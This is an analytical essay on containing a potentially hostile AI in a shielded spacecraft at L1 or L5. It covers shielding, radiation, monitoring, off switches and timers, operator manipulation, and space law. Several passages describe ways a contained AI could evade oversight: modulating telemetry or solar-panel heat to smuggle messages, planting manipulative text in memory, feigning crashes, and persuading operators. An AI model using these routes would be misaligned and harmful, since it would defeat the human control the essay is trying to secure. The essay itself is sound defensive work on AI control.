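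A cage in deep space avoids several of the problems it would have on the ground. Sound can't cross the vacuum, there are no neighbours in the building, and no cable leads to a power grid. Copper hardly weakens slowly changing magnetic fields, but nobody on Earth could detect them from that distance. Since no one will go in or out, the builders can weld the box shut and avoid having a door seal to maintain.

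Much of the spacecraft still has to be outside the box. The solar panels need sunlight, the radiators have to face dark sky, and the engine has to release its exhaust into space. Most of the orientation sensors are small cameras that need a view of the Sun or stars.

| Equipment | What has to cross the shield | How to limit the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | Two heavy conductors | A filter on each |
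| Radiators | Coolant, or only its heat | Many narrow metal pipes, or a heat exchanger in the wall |
| Engine and pointing sensors | Nothing, if a separate steering computer runs them | Keep that computer outside the AI's shield |
| Temperature and current sensors | Nothing, if they measure from outside | Limit how much of their data goes to Earth |
| Antenna | The authorised channel | An optical fibre in a narrow metal tube |
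| Air trapped at launch | The air itself | A vent narrow enough to block radio |

At 800 volts, a 1 MW power supply carries 1,250 amperes. It is simpler to filter than a supply on the ground because solar panels produce direct current. The filter does not have to pass alternating mains current, so it can start blocking signals at a much lower frequency. A missing or faulty filter would do more harm than on the ground, because stray signals could travel along the wires to the panels, which could act as an antenna. AI1 will be 70 metres across, which is half a wavelength at about 2 MHz. Radio waves that long mostly bounce off the Earth's upper atmosphere, so a listener would need a spacecraft, but shorter waves would reach the ground.

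Cooling 1 MW takes about 24 litres of water a second, a hundredth of what 100 MW needs. The water could cross the shield through about 150 holes in each direction, each 1 cm wide. A heat exchanger would be better, because water would freeze in the radiators if the computer stopped for long. The Space Station already uses heat exchangers, with water circulating inside and ammonia, which freezes at −78 °C, circulating outside.

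The builders could avoid coolant openings by using the shield itself as the radiator. The outer face of a closed box radiates about 413 watts per square metre at 300 K, so radiating 1 MW would take about 2,400 square metres, the surface area of a cube 20 metres on a side. Walls of 1 mm aluminium would weigh about 6.5 tonnes. The cube would have to sit in the shade of the solar panels, and pipes inside it would have to spread the heat evenly over the walls. The cube would be much too big to launch in one piece, so the builders would have to unfold or assemble it in space and close every seam there.

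Commercial designs may become harder to enclose. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a long satellite whose panels each combine solar cells, processors and a radiator, with copper links half a metre long carrying 800 gigabits a second. The design saves mass but has no central box for a cage to surround. Each panel would need its own shield, and every copper link between panels would require another opening in the shielding.

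Launch could damage any of these shields. Rojas (2026) notes in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* that the trip to low Earth orbit takes about 10 minutes and involves intense vibration and loads of up to 10 times the force of gravity. A cracked weld could ruin a shield that had passed every test on the ground. The builders could put a small test transmitter inside the box and a receiver outside so that the steering computer could check for leaks after launch, but the owners could do little about a leak except switch the machine off.

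Even with a perfect shield, the AI could send messages through the spacecraft's status reports. Controllers need to know the coolant temperature and the current from the solar panels, and both vary with the computer's workload. If the steering computer reported the current once a second and the AI could set it to eight distinguishable levels, each reading would carry 3 bits, enough to send about 20 characters a minute to Earth. Only people who see the data would receive the message, but they may be the people an AI wants to reach. Heaters that keep the total load constant would remove most of the signal, and reporting only hourly averages would slow any communication that remained.

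### What the heat gives away

Someone with an infrared telescope could learn roughly how much power the machine uses, but nothing directly about what it computes. The total heat would hardly change with the workload, because all the sunlight the panels absorb has to leave again. While the computer runs, 1 MW of the absorbed power travels down the wires and leaves as heat from the radiators. When the computer stops, the radiators go cold and that energy stays in the solar panels, which warm from about 35 °C to about 65 °C and give off some 40% more heat.

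An AI that could vary its workload could signal through the heat of its solar panels. The panels are thin, so a minute of idling would warm them by several degrees, which allows about one bit a minute. A nearby spacecraft could read the signal. A machine at L1 would be bright enough for a good infrared space telescope near Earth to detect, but it would appear within about 25 degrees of the Sun, where such telescopes generally cannot point. Heat from L5 would be 10,000 times weaker on arrival than heat from L1. The James Webb Space Telescope might be sensitive enough to detect it, but it cannot point closer than 85 degrees to the Sun, and L5 is 60 degrees away from the Sun.

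Outsiders who wanted to check that a dangerous machine was off could measure its heat instead of trusting the owners. The heaters that hide an AI's signals would prevent this check, since a megawatt of heating looks the same from outside as a megawatt of computing.

### Particles that a thin shield does not stop

The Earth's magnetic field deflects many of the charged particles that arrive from space, but L1 and L5 are far outside it. Galactic cosmic rays and solar particle events matter most there. Galactic cosmic rays come from outside the solar system at a fairly steady rate, and are mostly protons, with some helium and a small share of heavier nuclei such as iron. Solar particle events are bursts of protons from eruptions on the Sun. These bursts last for hours or days and vary enormously in size.

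A particle that passes through a chip knocks electrons loose along its path. The freed charge can flip a bit in memory or upset a calculation. It can also trigger latch-up, a short circuit inside the chip that may destroy it unless the power goes off quickly. Over the years, charge also builds up in the chip's insulating layers and degrades it. Engineers measure the accumulated radiation dose in rads, where one rad is a hundredth of a joule absorbed per kilogram.

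A Faraday cage cancels fields, but this does not stop particles such as fast protons, which metal slows only through many collisions with electrons. According to Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, a proton with an energy of 67 million electronvolts (MeV) can penetrate about 18 mm of aluminium or 6.5 mm of copper. A 1 mm copper sheet, which weakens a 1 MHz radio wave by some 240 dB, stops protons only up to about 23 MeV.

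Thicker walls help against solar protons. Eight racks might fit in a box of 5 by 3 by 2.5 metres, and surrounding it with 10 mm of aluminium would add about 2 tonnes. Thicker walls help much less against cosmic rays, which typically have an energy of around 1,000 MeV, enough for a proton to cross about 1.5 metres of aluminium if it hits no nucleus on the way. Walls that thick would weigh about 600 tonnes. The protons that hit nuclei produce showers of neutrons and other particles, some of which enter the box.

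### Google's tests of its AI chips

Google's Project Suncatcher is a research programme that aims to run AI on groups of solar-powered satellites. Its researchers, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, put Trillium, a Google AI processor (tensor processing unit, or TPU), and the ordinary server that controls it in a 67 MeV proton beam at the University of California, Davis. The chips ran memory tests, calculations and a complete AI model while the beam was on.

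The team estimated that a chip behind 10 mm of aluminium in their planned low orbit would receive about 150 rads a year, or 750 rads over a five-year mission. The chip's high-bandwidth memory was the first part affected by accumulated dose, with irregularities starting at 2,000 rads. Everything else worked up to the highest dose tested, 15,000 rads on a single chip, and accumulated dose caused no permanent failure.

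Momentary errors were much more common. The table shows the published rates converted to errors per chip (per server in the last two rows) for a year in Google's orbit and for a solar storm like the one of August 1972. In that storm, roughly four billion protons with enough energy to cross 10 mm of aluminium passed through each square centimetre. This is about 500 rads by the conversion that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use for their beam.

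| Type of error | Average dose per error | One year in low orbit (150 rads) | Storm of August 1972 (500 rads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result with no warning | 17 rads | 9 | 29 |
| Memory error that the chip detects but cannot correct | 44 rads | 3 | 11 |
| Crash of the AI chip | 5,000 rads | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| Crash from the server's processor | 450 rads | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Crash from the server's memory | 400 rads | 0.4 | 1.3 |

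At nine silent errors a year, a chip that answers one request a second gets about one result in 3 million wrong. Google's team considers this probably acceptable for running a finished model, but leaves open whether it is acceptable for training, where an unnoticed error can affect everything the model learns afterwards. A machine with 550 such chips would make about 13 silent errors a day in Google's orbit, and around 16,000 during the storm.

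The results are good evidence that ordinary AI chips can survive years of exposure to protons. They are weaker evidence that the chips would survive at L1 and L5, because the beam contained no heavier nuclei, which are more common beyond the Earth's magnetic field. An iron nucleus frees nearly 700 times as much charge along its path as a proton of the same speed, so it can cause latch-up in a chip that protons leave unharmed. The results also may not apply to newer chips. According to the same paper, sensitivity to single particles used to fall as manufacturers made transistors smaller, but has stopped falling in the most recent generations.

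In quiet periods the total dose would be lower at L5 than in Google's orbit. Cosmic rays at L5 deliver only about 10 to 20 rads a year, whereas a satellite in low orbit repeatedly crosses a region over the South Atlantic where protons trapped by the Earth's magnetic field come close to the planet. The danger at L5 comes mainly from heavy nuclei and rare storms. The owners could switch the AI off during a storm and restart it from a saved copy afterwards. This would prevent wrong results, but radiation damage to the hardware would still accumulate.

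Radiation-hardened chips exist, but *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) describes them as expensive, slower and several generations out of date, and rules them out for affordable AI in orbit. They suit smaller jobs, and Starlink satellites use some. SOHO and ACE, whose electronics were built for space, each worked near L1 for more than 25 years. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends deciding function by function which parts need hardened chips and which can use commercial ones with backups. In a contained machine, the steering computer and any device that can cut the AI's power should be hardened, because they must keep working during a storm that crashes everything else.

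*AI Infrastructure in Space* recommends several layers of protection for the commercial chips. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits, and regular sweeps through the memory fix them before they accumulate. Several processors can repeat a critical calculation and compare answers, and checkpoints limit how much work a crash destroys. The survey also recommends secure updates of models and drivers after launch, but these require a permanent way to send new software to the isolated machine, and its owners may have wanted to leave out that kind of connection.

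### Years without a repair

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say that replacing failed chips by hand is impractical in space and suggest that the simplest solution is to launch spares. The table shows the share of chips still working if a constant fraction of them fails each year.

| Failures per year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 46% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 21% |
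| 20% | 33% | 11% | 4% |

Nobody knows which row applies to AI chips in solar orbit. If 5% of chips failed each year, a machine that needed 550 working chips after five years would have to start with about 710, or about 920 if it needed them after ten. Leaving the spares switched off would reduce wear, but radiation would still reach them.

Failures in shared equipment are a bigger risk than failures of single chips. A radiator of 1,200 square metres is a large target for small meteoroids, and if all the coolant ran in one loop, one puncture could stop the whole computer. With eight separate loops, a puncture would remove an eighth of the cooling. Pumps, power converters and the switches that connect the chips need backups for the same reason. AI1's design already has redundant pumping loops.

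Gradual failure also makes it hard to predict when an abandoned machine will stop. If 5% of the remaining chips failed each year, about a tenth would still work after 45 years, provided the power and cooling lasted. An owner who wants the machine to stop at a particular time needs a reliable off switch.

### Computers in orbit in late 2026

Google launched its first Suncatcher satellite on a shared SpaceX rocket on 1 October 2026 (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). The satellite is the size of a refrigerator and carries four TPUs. Google built it with the Earth-imaging company Planet, which had originally planned two satellites that would fly together and exchange data at high speed. At the end of October, Google reported the first AI response from a data-centre TPU in orbit (Beals, 2026, *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype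 satellite*).

The satellite will run experiments for about a year, but its chips can work for only 15 minutes at a time before they have to shut down and cool off, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Google is taking the data center race off-planet*. This limit applies to one small satellite, and a larger radiator would allow continuous work. But nobody has yet shown a radiator in space handling the steady load of even one AI rack.

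AI1, SpaceX's planned data center satellite, is meant to do that. SpaceX lists its computing power as 150 kilowatts at peak and 120 on average. TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* compares this with a single rack of Nvidia's GB300 processors, rated at 140 kilowatts. A 1 MW machine would use as much power as about seven AI1 satellites at peak. No AI1 satellite appears to have flown by early December 2026. SpaceX announced the design in June and planned to launch two prototypes into an orbit about 600 km up in early 2027.

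In December Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a computer for orbital data centres. It packs 72 Vera Rubin AI processors and 36 ordinary processors into a third of their normal size, and should launch with SpaceX in 2027, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth*. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, has proposed a network of 51,600 satellites. The computers that have run in orbit so far are much smaller. Besides Google's four chips, the main example is the single Nvidia H100 processor that Starcloud launched in 2025. *Space-CIM* (2026) lists training nanoGPT, a small language model often used for teaching, among that processor's tasks.

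All of these computers are in low Earth orbit or meant for it. Their cooling results should apply well to L1 and L5, where a radiator would work better because it doesn't face a warm planet. Their radiation results will apply less well. Satellites that pass near the poles, as Google's and SpaceX's designs do, have less magnetic protection there and receive part of a solar storm, but for most of each orbit they are better protected than a machine at L5 would be.

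These projects provide no evidence about isolation, because their owners want the computers connected. AI1 will send its results by laser to the Starlink network, and Google's full design needs links of about 10 terabits a second between satellites a few hundred metres apart. The published descriptions mention no shield to keep a computer's signals in. Operators can also correct software on a satellite in low orbit within seconds and send up a replacement within months. The projects therefore do not test whether a large AI computer can run for years with little help.

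*Starcloud's AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit* (Boyle, 2026) reports that a spacecraft from the company Firefly is due to carry another Starcloud computer into orbit around the Moon in 2028, the first planned exception to low Earth orbit. The Moon spends most of each month outside the Earth's magnetic field, so the chips would face much the same cosmic rays and solar storms as a machine at L1 or L5.

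## What isolation cannot settle: outputs, operators and shutdown

Customers of an orbital data centre pay for answers, and the owners of a contained AI would presumably want answers too. They can't get any without an authorised channel, through which the AI can also influence whoever reads its output. One commenter in *Isolated AI with no chat whatsoever* doubts that containing a strong AI is especially hard, and thinks the difficulty is doing so "while getting anything useful out of it".

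Another participant suggests freezing the machine and looking through its memory. But the AI could leave a message there, or fill its code with text designed to manipulate anyone who reads it. A third participant replies that the AI would have to write such text without a clear model of human minds, and that people would probably notice its failed attempts. That reply was more convincing in about 2012 than it is now, because today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

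### How much output to allow

In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) sort containment measures by how much they burden the developers of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. A light measure is about as much of a burden as adopting a new software library. A medium one noticeably reduces performance or slows development, and a heavy one severely limits the AI's usefulness. As an extreme example, they describe letting the AI answer only a few multiple-choice questions. They expect this to prevent it from persuading people to release it, but also to make it much harder to use, develop and study.

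An answer to a question with four options carries two bits, so a thousand answers carry 2,000 bits, or about 250 characters of text. That is too little for a useful program or a long argument, but it does not limit the damage that can follow when people act on an answer. For example, a single bit is enough to falsely tell a drug company that a compound is safe to test on people.

Owners can rely on an answer more safely if they can check it without trusting the AI. Mathematical proofs are the clearest case because a computer can verify every step, while business plans and medical advice have no comparable test. One LessWrong commenter imagines an AI that replaces itself with a provably friendly one and supplies the proof. Another would accept the replacement if people could verify the proof, though they would also have to define "friendly" correctly.

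Owners can also limit how often they use the machine. Turchin calculates that if each use carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic error, there would be about a 90 per cent chance of completing a thousand uses without one. At L5, a thousand questions would take at least 11.5 days if each had to wait for the previous answer. But nobody knows the chance of catastrophe per use, and it probably rises with the AI's abilities. Turchin thinks that a sufficiently intelligent AI would be unsafe to run even once.

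### What an air gap leaves undone

Babcock and colleagues list six things that a container for testing an AGI should do:

1. Block unintended inputs and outputs.
2. Keep the AI from falsifying logs and debugging information.
3. Run reliable checks that can shut the AI down.
4. Let researchers repeat a test exactly.
5. Restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards.
6. Keep separate tests from communicating with one another.

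An air gap helps mainly with the first requirement, and only partly, because it doesn't block stray radio emissions. A cage or a distant orbit blocks more channels, but neither stops an AI from showing its developers a false log. Babcock and colleagues say that air gaps also significantly burden developers, who may connect a machine unintentionally while working around a technical problem, but their survey gives no figures for that burden. Their argument that air gaps are too narrow is stronger, because it follows from what the other five requirements involve.

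Turchin guesses, without a calculation, that boxing might have a 10 per cent chance of stopping a hostile AI. This figure applies when other defences have probably already failed, since Turchin thinks anyone who needs the box has probably made a serious mistake earlier. It is therefore little help in judging how well a cage would hold an AI that its designers had also made less inclined to escape.

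### RAND's case for physical limits

Two RAND researchers, Vermeer and Heitzenrater, are more hopeful. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, they summarise their own report on defending against a superintelligent AI. They hypothesise that because even a superintelligent AI must obey physics and mathematics, engineers may be able to build reliable safeguards on the limits these impose. These limits concern how much computation a problem requires, how much information a signal can carry, and what anyone can do to physical objects.

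Security engineers already work this way. They start with basic building blocks, such as a cipher, combine them into procedures, add rules that keep the procedures usable, and specify what an attacker can do. Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate the method with two people, Alice and Bob, who exchange a message that an AI called AIvan tries to intercept. AIvan's assumed abilities grow from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, and the defenders add protections in response:

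- They move the keys offline.
- They add Faraday shielding.
- They switch to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.
- They finally use a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and that they never use again.

With a one-time pad, every possible message of the same length is equally consistent with the encrypted text, so no attacker can work out which one Alice sent, however intelligent it is or however much computing power it has. The earlier layers give weaker guarantees. Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect each layer to make AIvan use time, computing power or energy, and to make people more likely to notice the attack. They do not claim that the whole system would be impossible to defeat.

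Physical limits apply even to a superintelligent AI, which cannot make a weak radio signal arrive stronger by being clever. The calculations for a shielded Wi-Fi chip at L5 hold whatever software the chip is running. But attackers rarely defeat security by breaking the mathematics behind it. Stuxnet crossed an air gap on a USB stick, and a Faraday cage stops working when somebody opens the door. If people with ordinary abilities can get around these measures, an AI that can persuade or deceive the staff might too.

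The example also leaves out the hardest part of containment. Unlike Alice and Bob, who never need to hear from AIvan, the owners of a contained AI need to hear from it, because it is at one end of the authorised channel. A one-time pad would protect the conversation from eavesdroppers but still deliver the AI's messages to its operators intact.

### Persuading the operators

The best-known evidence that an AI could talk its way out comes from a role-playing game. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played the AI over a text link and convinced people playing its gatekeepers to release it. Babcock and colleagues note that the gatekeepers had a financial incentive to refuse, and that others repeated the result. The games show that a human can sometimes persuade a gatekeeper with text alone, but not how often trained staff would give in, because there were few games and the players were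 volunteers who knew that no real AI would get out. Yudkowsky also kept the winning arguments secret.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that persuasion is uncertain and that a failed attempt may expose the AI. They recommend requiring several people to authorise an action, or dividing a secret among them so that none of them can use it alone. Suppose an AI has a 30 per cent chance of persuading any given operator, independently of the others.

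| Rule for opening the channel | Chance that the AI succeeds |
|---|---|
| One operator decides | 30% |
| Any three of five must agree, and refusals go unreported | 16% |
| Any three of five must agree, and the first refusal ends the attempt | 3% |
| Three operators must agree, and there are no others to ask | 3% |

Spare keyholders protect the owners against illness and lost keys, but they also give the AI more people to try, an advantage that reporting removes. The figures depend heavily on the operators deciding independently, which is doubtful if all five read the same output, work for the same manager and face the same deadline. An argument that convinces one may well convince the rest. An AI that learned from its failures would also improve its chances with each new person.

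To protect operators from manipulation, Turchin suggests that a group discuss every communication with the AI, that a separate supervisor watch the operators, and that the AI have no personal information about any of them. Turchin also proposes a simpler AI to monitor the operators' emotions, drowsiness and access to data. The model is aviation, where pilots make several mistakes an hour but a second pilot, air traffic controllers and automatic systems catch nearly all of them. The comparison is encouraging about accidental mistakes but weaker for containment, because an AI could study the operators and look for an error they would all make.

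Turchin would also delay messages so that people have time to think. An answer from L5 would automatically take 8.3 minutes to arrive, but that is little time to consider a new argument. Owners could give people more time without a launch by holding messages for a day in a building on Earth.

Shared authorisation works best for actions that need a key, such as opening a door or connecting a network. It is less effective at controlling output that people already have permission to use. An operator can be persuaded by the AI's advice and act on it after work without anyone else's approval. Vermeer and Heitzenrater make a reasonable case that owners can make a deliberate escape difficult and risky for an AI, but they have not shown that owners can safely follow its advice.

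### Watching a machine from eight minutes away

A machine with no link to the outside cannot receive a command, and nobody can tell what it is doing. Every measure that makes isolation more complete therefore reduces control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a separate RAND publication, recommends that developers prepare rapid and flexible containment measures, which distance makes difficult.

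Suppose an AI at L5 starts sending prohibited data at noon. The first sign reaches Earth at about 12:08, and a stop command sent immediately reaches the machine just before 12:17. In those 16.6 minutes, a link of 3 megabits a second can carry about 370 megabytes. The owners' ground station can discard the data as soon as it detects the problem, but the owners cannot stop anyone else with a suitable dish from recording it. From L1 the round trip takes only 10 seconds, so the time people need to decide would matter far more than the distance.

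*Glass Box at Orbit* (2026) raises a related concern about satellites in low Earth orbit, which may operate without human control for 86 minutes of each orbit. It concludes that existing orbital computing platforms have no system for checking an AI's decisions as it makes them. Its claim that operators cannot take such a computer offline goes too far, since they can send a command at the next contact. The three sites of NASA's network could in principle keep a computer at L5 in view all day, but they could never react to it quickly.

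An automatic monitor beside the AI could react within a fraction of a second. Babcock and colleagues call such a device a tripwire and want it to shut the AI down if the AI seems to malfunction or explores parts of the computer it should not touch. The AI should be unable to remove the tripwires or examine them in detail. But somebody has to decide in advance what counts as suspicious, and a mistake is hard to correct at L5. Letting the owners update the monitor from Earth would also let a thief who steals their codes update it, but without updates it can check only for tricks its designers knew about before launch.

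### An off switch or a timer

Turchin lists a remote off switch, which cuts the AI's power on command, and a timer, which cuts the power unless the AI is regularly cleared to continue. Turchin suggests a timer that requires human confirmation every hour or so.

The timer normally responds more slowly. If the owners send a renewal just before the first sign of trouble reaches them, the machine gets another hour after the renewal arrives and could run for almost 77 minutes after the event. The timer works better when the link fails.

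| What happens | Remote off switch | One-hour timer |
|---|---|---|
| The owners notice trouble and the link works | The machine stops after 16.6 minutes at the earliest | It stops within about 77 minutes |
| The link fails | The machine keeps running | It stops within an hour |
| The owners abandon the machine | It runs until it breaks down | It stops within an hour |
| The AI persuades or deceives the operators | It keeps running | It keeps running while they renew |
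| The AI gains control of the device | It keeps running | It keeps running |

Owners could install both, since a command would usually be faster and the timer would work without one.

A timer also stops machines that are behaving well. If one hourly renewal in a thousand were lost, the machine would stop about nine times a year. Allowing one missed renewal would reduce this to about once a century if losses were independent, but a broken antenna or a wildfire near a ground station can block every renewal for hours. SOHO's controllers lost contact with the spacecraft for almost six weeks. A timer long enough to outlast such an outage would also let a hostile AI keep running for about six weeks after renewals stopped.

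The owners also have to prevent the AI from forging renewals. One way is a chain of codes, which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport described in 1981 as a method for protecting passwords:

1. On Earth, the owners choose a secret random number. They put it through a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse, and repeat this on each result 87,660 times, once for every hour in ten years.
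2. Before launch, they store only the last result in the timer.
3. To renew, they send the value that comes just before the stored one in the chain.
4. The timer puts this value through the function once. If the result matches what it has stored, it allows another hour and stores the new value.

An AI that read the timer's memory would find only values the owners had already used. RAND's argument supports this kind of safeguard because it relies on mathematics rather than on outwitting the AI. But an operator can still be talked into sending the next code. Staff who find the hourly task tedious may also automate it, and the timer would then respond only to a broken link.

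The switch can also fail. In the 1 MW machine, the main conductors carry 1,250 amperes, enough to weld a pair of contacts together. Two switches in series would be safer, and both should need a small current to stay closed, so that they open if the control circuit loses power. They would have to be part of the trusted equipment outside the AI's shield because, as Babcock and colleagues point out, an AGI that understands its situation may find ways to get around an off button.

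Stopping the computer leaves the AI in storage. If the owners encrypt the stored copy and keep the computer's key only in memory that is erased when it loses power, cutting the power makes the copy unreadable. They could restart the machine by sending the key again, if they still trusted the people who held it. One LessWrong commenter suggests that an AI might pretend to crash and wait for someone to plug something in. Nobody could plug anything in at L5, but engineers on Earth would want to read the logs to find out what went wrong. Turchin warns that the logs of a stopped superintelligent AI could be part of its escape plan.

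### Copies, components and other developers

An orbit isolates only the copy of the AI that is on the spacecraft. Developers normally keep the model's weights, earlier versions and training code on Earth. Without these backups, a single punctured coolant loop or failed launch could destroy the whole investment. But if a copy on Earth escapes or is stolen, isolating the machine at L5 does nothing to contain that copy. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that stopping a determined state from stealing model weights may be impossible without government help.

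Parrack and Moorhouse conclude that data would be substantially harder to steal from a data centre in orbit than from one on the ground. A satellite has no staff, visitors or USB ports that anyone can reach. The ground stations remain vulnerable, however. In 2022, hackers disabled thousands of Viasat's satellite modems across Europe by attacking equipment on the ground. Parrack and Moorhouse also worry about tampering before launch, and suggest launching the satellites "empty" and sending the weights up later over an encrypted link.

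That plan protects the weights from people who handle the spacecraft, but it requires a copy on Earth. Sending a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, from a 70-metre dish with a 20-kilowatt transmitter to a 3-metre dish at L5 would take about three days, even at the theoretical limit of a 10 MHz channel. The owners could then erase their copy, but they could not prove to outsiders that nobody had made another. Parrack and Moorhouse's alternative, training the AI in space, would avoid this problem, but a 1 MW machine is far too small to train a leading model.

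Compromised hardware may be harder to deal with. Harris and Harris report that the United States relies on Chinese manufacturers for key data centre components, many of which can be tampered with. Technicians can remove a suspicious part on the ground, but not at L5. The most dangerous place for a hidden circuit would be outside the cage, in the radio or the steering computer. A hidden circuit in the radio could use the antenna, whereas a secret transmitter next to the AI's processors would still have to get its signal through the metal walls.

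Isolating one AI also doesn't affect the others. Turchin calls boxing a local solution because some developers may not use it, through negligence or bad intentions. Babcock and colleagues write that the containment methods proposed before 2016 seemed too burdensome for competing projects. A developer that sent its best model to L5 would lose time and the ability to make repairs, and most of its customers would go to rivals whose models stayed on Earth. Governments could require everyone to isolate such systems, but the outcome would then depend on enforcement in many countries at once.

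If an uncontained AI spread widely, the isolated one would offer little help. In a separate RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread around the world. Disrupting the internet would severely damage society and probably miss some copies, and "hunter/killer" programs to track them down remain speculative. This is a good reason to contain every dangerous AI, not just the most advanced one.

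### Finding and inspecting the spacecraft

Outsiders might not know that a contained machine existed. In January 2025 the Minor Planet Center, which keeps the official list of asteroids, announced a new one and withdrew it less than 17 hours later. The object was a Tesla car that SpaceX had launched into orbit around the Sun in 2018. Astronomy's *Astronomers just deleted an asteroid* (2025) reports that the US Space Force tracks satellites near Earth, but operators are not required to publish the paths of spacecraft in deep space. The astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell calls deep space "largely unregulated". AstroForge, an asteroid mining company, planned to keep its spacecraft's destination secret and disclosed it only after astronomers objected.

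An amateur picked the car out of public telescope data, which is evidence that amateurs can find an artificial object in solar orbit. But the car passes within about 240,000 km of Earth, and a machine at L5 would stay more than 600 times as far away. Even if a telescope detected the machine, it could not show which software the machine was running.

Visiting an AI at L5 would be slow and legally difficult. The basic rules are in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty (reprinted in United Nations, 2002). Article XII requires states to open their stations and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to representatives of other states, given reasonable notice and on a basis of reciprocity, but it does not mention spacecraft in open space. Other states could therefore visit an AI on the Moon, where alby13 proposed putting one, but the operators of an AI at L5 could refuse visits. Article XI asks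 states to tell the UN Secretary-General about the nature and location of their activities, but only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable".

Guarding the machine is also difficult. Parrack and Moorhouse report that China, Russia and the United States are developing vehicles that can approach satellites to inspect or disable them. Those vehicles are for use around the Earth, but a guard ship at L5 would need its own 14-month journey, fuel to stop and a link to its commanders. It could also become a target for the AI's persuasion or hacking. Without a guard, a hostile visitor would have plenty of time to act after arriving. Inspectors could accomplish more on the ground, where they could examine the hardware, watch workers close the shield and stay with the spacecraft until launch.

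### Who is responsible under the Outer Space Treaty

The treaty divides responsibility for a private spacecraft among states that may not be the same.

| Article | What it provides | State concerned |
|---|---|---|
| VI | Responsibility for national activities; authorisation and "continuing supervision" of private ones | The "appropriate" state |
| VII | Liability for damage to other states and their citizens | Any state that launches the object, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or launch site |
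| VIII | Jurisdiction and control over the object | The state that has it on its register |

Recent legal writing about orbital computing sometimes blurs these roles. JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), an opinion article by Vishal Sharma, assigns the supervision in Article VI to the launching state, but the treaty assigns it to "the appropriate State Party". According to Project DISCO, a technology policy website, people usually take this to mean the state where the operator is registered. The site also says that the United States licenses launches, radio frequencies and Earth observation from space, but has no specific rules for AI data centres in space.

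JURIST also argues that states cannot easily shut down, punish or inspect AI in orbit. The point about inspection is fair, but a court can still fine the company, arrest its managers or order its ground stations to send an off command. These legal powers have little practical effect once the operator has lost control of the spacecraft.

In *What if AI data centres were put in space?*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Vale (2026) calls the legal position a grey zone. The treaty does not explicitly cover data, and the jurisdiction rules in the recent UN Convention against Cybercrime cover ships and aircraft but not satellites. Some people have therefore asked regulators to consider a "digital flag state", whose law would apply to the computing on board, much as a ship follows the law of the country whose flag it flies. This could settle which country's courts should act, but it would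 not give them any new way to reach the machine.

Much of this work concerns commercial satellites near the Earth. National Law Review's *When Satellites Think for Themselves* (2026) argues that jurisdiction, accountability and auditing largely break down when an AI passes over every country in an hour or two. A machine at L5 passes over no country, but accountability is still a problem. Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty covers damage caused by a space object, but its drafters were mainly thinking of crashes and debris. If an AI at L5 persuaded someone on Earth to sabotage a power station, lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the spacecraft had caused the damage.

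Sharma proposes building monitoring programs into the hardware to send regulators cryptographic proof that the computer was following the law. A digital signature would show that a report came from the right device and that nobody had altered it on the way, but the AI could still have deceived the monitor. The reports would also need a permanent channel to Earth, and they would have to be detailed enough to be useful but restricted enough that the AI could not hide messages in them.

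Article VI may rule out the most complete form of isolation for a private company's AI in solar orbit. The treaty does not define the "continuing supervision" it requires, but a government would struggle to argue that it was supervising a machine that sent no reports and accepted no commands.
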